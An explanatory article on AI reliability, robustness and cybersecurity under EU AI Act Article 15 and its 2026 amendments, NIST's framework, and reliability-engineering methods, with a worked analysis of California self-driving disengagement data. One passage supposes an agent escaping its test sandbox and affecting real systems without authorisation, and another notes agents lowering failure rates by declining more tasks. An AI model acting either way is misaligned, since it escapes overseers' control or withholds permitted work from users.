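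Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page), high-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it, but need not declare a level of robustness.

Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those arising from contact with people or other systems. Under the article, robustness can be achieved through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A second copy of a language model would be a poor backup, since copies of the same model tend to fail together. If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider has to guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later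 inputs.

The cybersecurity requirement covers attempts by outsiders to change how the system behaves, including inputs designed to cause mistakes and tampering with training data.

The article doesn't use the word "reliability". It requires resilience as part of both robustness and cybersecurity, not as a separate requirement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets both terms as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance.

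That analysis also covers Article 55, which sets separate duties for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. They must test these models, including with deliberate attacks, protect them against intrusion, and report serious incidents. Article 15 applies to the finished high-risk system, so a bank that builds a loan assistant on such a model still needs its own evidence that the assistant is robust.

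### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The omnibus's preamble attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up the responsible authorities.

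The amendments left the wording of Article 15 alone but changed when and how it applies:

- A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- A system that meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The provider still has to show that it is accurate and robust.
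- For some regulated products, the Commission can limit the requirements where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.
- AI that only assists users or makes a service more efficient doesn't count as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The exemption for existing systems works better for machines that stay the same for years than for online services that change every week. A bank that replaces the model behind its loan assistant in 2028 will have to decide whether this is a significant change to the assistant's design. If it is, the whole assistant comes under the high-risk rules.

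### How reliability engineers adapt their methods

Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. Neither NIST's definitions nor Article 15 supplies all three for a particular system. Pan and colleagues also review established reliability engineering methods, such as accelerated testing and incident reporting, and work out what has to change for AI.

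In failure mode and effects analysis, one of these methods, engineers list the ways a system can fail and record the causes of each failure, its signs and the controls that could prevent or limit it. Pan and colleagues sort AI failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network and governance around it. One incident can involve all four. During a security test, an agent might find a way out of its isolated environment (a component failure), carry on when it should have stopped (a loop failure) and affect real systems without authorisation (a conduct failure), while nobody supervises the test properly (a governance failure).

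Accelerated testing needs a new definition of stress when it is applied to AI. An engineer can run pump seals hotter than normal and, knowing how heat speeds up wear, estimate how long they would last at ordinary temperatures. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate tests of AI: running many more tasks than usual, making the inputs harder, or disturbing the surroundings, for example by making tools fail.

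Running 100,000 ordinary conversations in a night can give a direct estimate of the failure rate if the mix is realistic. Tests with harder inputs can give that estimate only if somebody knows how to convert failures under stress into failures in ordinary use. In an experiment summarised by Pan and colleagues, Faddi and colleagues attacked an image classifier with noise of set strengths and tracked how its accuracy fell and recovered as they retrained it. Unlike a reworded question, noise has a numerical strength. Pan and colleagues propose using accelerated tests mainly to see how performance declines and whether safeguards detect and contain the failures.

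Incident reporting in this tradition includes recording each failure, looking for its cause, making a repair and checking whether the repair worked. This process leads to reliability growth, the fall in a product's failure rate as developers find and fix its faults. If people use the product at a steady rate, reliability growth makes N(t), the number of failures up to time t, rise more and more slowly.

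Repairing an AI system, such as by retraining the model or tightening an agent's permissions, may also change what the system can do. An agent that becomes more cautious may fail less often because it declines more tasks. Since Pan and colleagues count a justified refusal as a success, an operator should track the share of tasks completed as well as the failure rate.

Because use is rarely steady, engineers divide failures by exposure, the amount of use in which they occurred. For example, an agent might make 30 unauthorised tool calls out of 100,000 in the month before a repair and 45 out of 300,000 in the month after. Its failure rate would have halved, from 0.30 to 0.15 per 1,000 calls, even though the number of failures rose by half.

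The failure rate also depends on the unit chosen. If two agents each fail one task in 100, a customer who wants a task done would see no difference between them. But if one makes ten tool calls per task and the other makes 50, the second agent's failure rate per call is one-fifth of the first's.

### What 479 disengagements show

Pan and colleagues illustrate exposure with self-driving cars. Companies that test them on public roads in California report every disengagement, which is when a car leaves autonomous mode. Four companies reported 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. The mileages below are calculated from the published counts and rates, and the ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals based on the paper's standard errors.

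| Company | Disengagements | Miles (approximate) | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | 0.083 | −2.1% (−5.1% to +1.0%) |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | 0.120 | −7.0% (−9.1% to −4.7%) |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% (−3.6% to +5.5%) |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% (−20% to −6%) |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much further than the others. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo but seven times the rate.

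To look for reliability growth, Pan and colleagues fitted this model to each company's monthly totals:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means that the rate per mile is falling. For Waymo, β was −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. That distribution describes events that occur independently at a given rate, and its variance equals its mean. Under that assumption, the estimate was 1.9 standard errors below zero, which is borderline by the usual statistical standard for a trend.

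Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that a Poisson distribution predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. One possible reason is that disengagements come in clusters, for example when a difficult route causes several in the same month. Ten disengagements with one cause provide less information than ten with separate causes. Correcting for overdispersion multiplies the standard error by the square root of 2.03, to 0.016. The estimate is then 1.3 standard errors below zero, and the apparent trend is no longer distinguishable from chance. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remain clear after the same correction.

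The data are compatible with no change, but also with a fall of 2.1% a month, which would amount to nearly 40% over two years. Waymo's cars may therefore still have been improving. Pan and colleagues recommend that the company keep monitoring rather than report progress.

The rates don't show whose cars were safest either. They count disengagements rather than crashes, and a disengagement often depends on a test driver's decision to take over. A cautious driver therefore raises the rate, and a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody interrupts isn't counted. Companies may also have driven on different kinds of road, and the monthly totals don't show differences between vehicles.

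### Missing denominators in generative AI

Despite these weaknesses, the Californian data allow a comparison that nobody can yet make for chatbots and agents. Public registries describe incidents such as wrong advice, deleted data and leaked information, but not how many conversations or tool calls took place without one. If a registry lists 40 incidents for one company's agent and ten for another's, the first agent may be worse, or it may have ten times as many users. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident descriptions to classify causes and do not calculate rates from them.

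Some companies publish partial figures. Anthropic disclosed the share of requests that its 2025 routing fault sent to the wrong servers, but this figure doesn't measure how many answers were wrong. In benchmarks, the total number of tasks is known, but the tasks are simulated and the faults are often planted. Pan and colleagues want a public repository of failures in actual use that records each system's exposure, software version, tools, permissions and repairs, but companies often treat such data as proprietary.

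The post *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* likewise called for consistent ways to collect and share failure data. Governments are still at an early stage in this work. In November 2026 NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, the findings of a workshop on managing what it now calls "super intelligence" incidents. The areas it lists for further work include monitoring, collecting evidence and sharing incident information.

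### One wrong answer under three documents

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot, "Is there a late fee if I pay on the 3rd?" and gets the right answer. Another customer types "paid on 3rd, late fee or not" and gets the wrong one. This doesn't show that the rewording caused the failure, because the chatbot samples its answers and can also get the original question wrong. If it is right in 19 of 20 runs with the first wording and 18 of 20 with the second, there is little evidence of a robustness problem. If it is right in only 8 of 20 with the second, the wording clearly matters.

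Assuming that the wording does matter, the failure comes under different headings in the three documents. So do an attacker's rewording and the ability to recover:

| Document | A customer's ordinary rewording | An attacker's rewording | Slow recovery after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's framework | Reliability and robustness | Security and resilience | Resilience |
| Article 15, for high-risk systems | Robustness, and possibly accuracy | Cybersecurity | Robustness, or cybersecurity after an attack |
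| Pan and colleagues | Reliability, in its robustness dimension | Reliability, if the stated conditions include attacks | Recoverability |

Under NIST's definitions, a wrong answer to an abbreviated question is a failure of reliability, because such questions are part of expected use. It is also a failure of robustness, because it shows that performance varies with circumstances. Pan and colleagues would classify it as "brittleness to perturbation" in their failure analysis. Typical causes are fragile prompts and reliance on superficial cues in the text, and testers can detect the problem by paraphrasing a request and checking for a large change in performance.

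Article 15 wouldn't apply to this chatbot. If a bank's loan assistant made the same kind of mistake, it would mainly be a robustness failure, because it arose from an inconsistency in how people write. One wrong answer would not by itself break the law, since Article 15 requires only that the system be as resilient as possible and have an appropriate level of accuracy.

The documents differ most over attacks. Pan and colleagues include hostile conditions among those a reliability claim covers. Zhao treats security as a separate claim, and the Princeton team left attacks out of its reliability tests. A company could therefore truthfully call an assistant reliable in Zhao's sense even if the assistant fails the standard of Pan and colleagues.

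Article 15 uses "consistently" to mean maintaining an appropriate level of performance over the system's life. A loan assistant that wrongly rejects the same applicant every time would be perfectly consistent by the Princeton team's measure, but that would not help it meet the legal requirement.

### What a provider would have to prove

A robustness score alone cannot prove compliance with Article 15, because it may measure something other than what the law requires. It is safer to state what the testers did in each test, what they counted as a failure and how much use the test covered. A provider can then report the same result under whichever term a document uses. For instance, a test of how quickly staff restore a failed assistant would support a claim of resilience under NIST's framework and a claim of robustness under the Act.

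The accuracy figure a provider declares can depend on how the test questions are worded. Suppose a loan assistant answers 98% of test questions correctly in the provider's own wording and 94% in the wording of real applicants. Dividing the second figure by the first, as the Princeton team does, gives a robustness score of 0.96. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the assistant's accuracy but doesn't specify which wording to use. NIST recommends test sets that represent expected use, which would make 94% the better figure to declare.

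It is less clear how high the figure must be. One provider might consider 94% appropriate and another 99%, and they have no agreed threshold to use until the delayed technical standards arrive. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Without them, a provider would have to justify its threshold by the harm that a wrong answer could do. For a loan assistant, that means setting separate limits for clumsy explanations and wrongful rejections, as Zhao's billing example sets one for serious failures.
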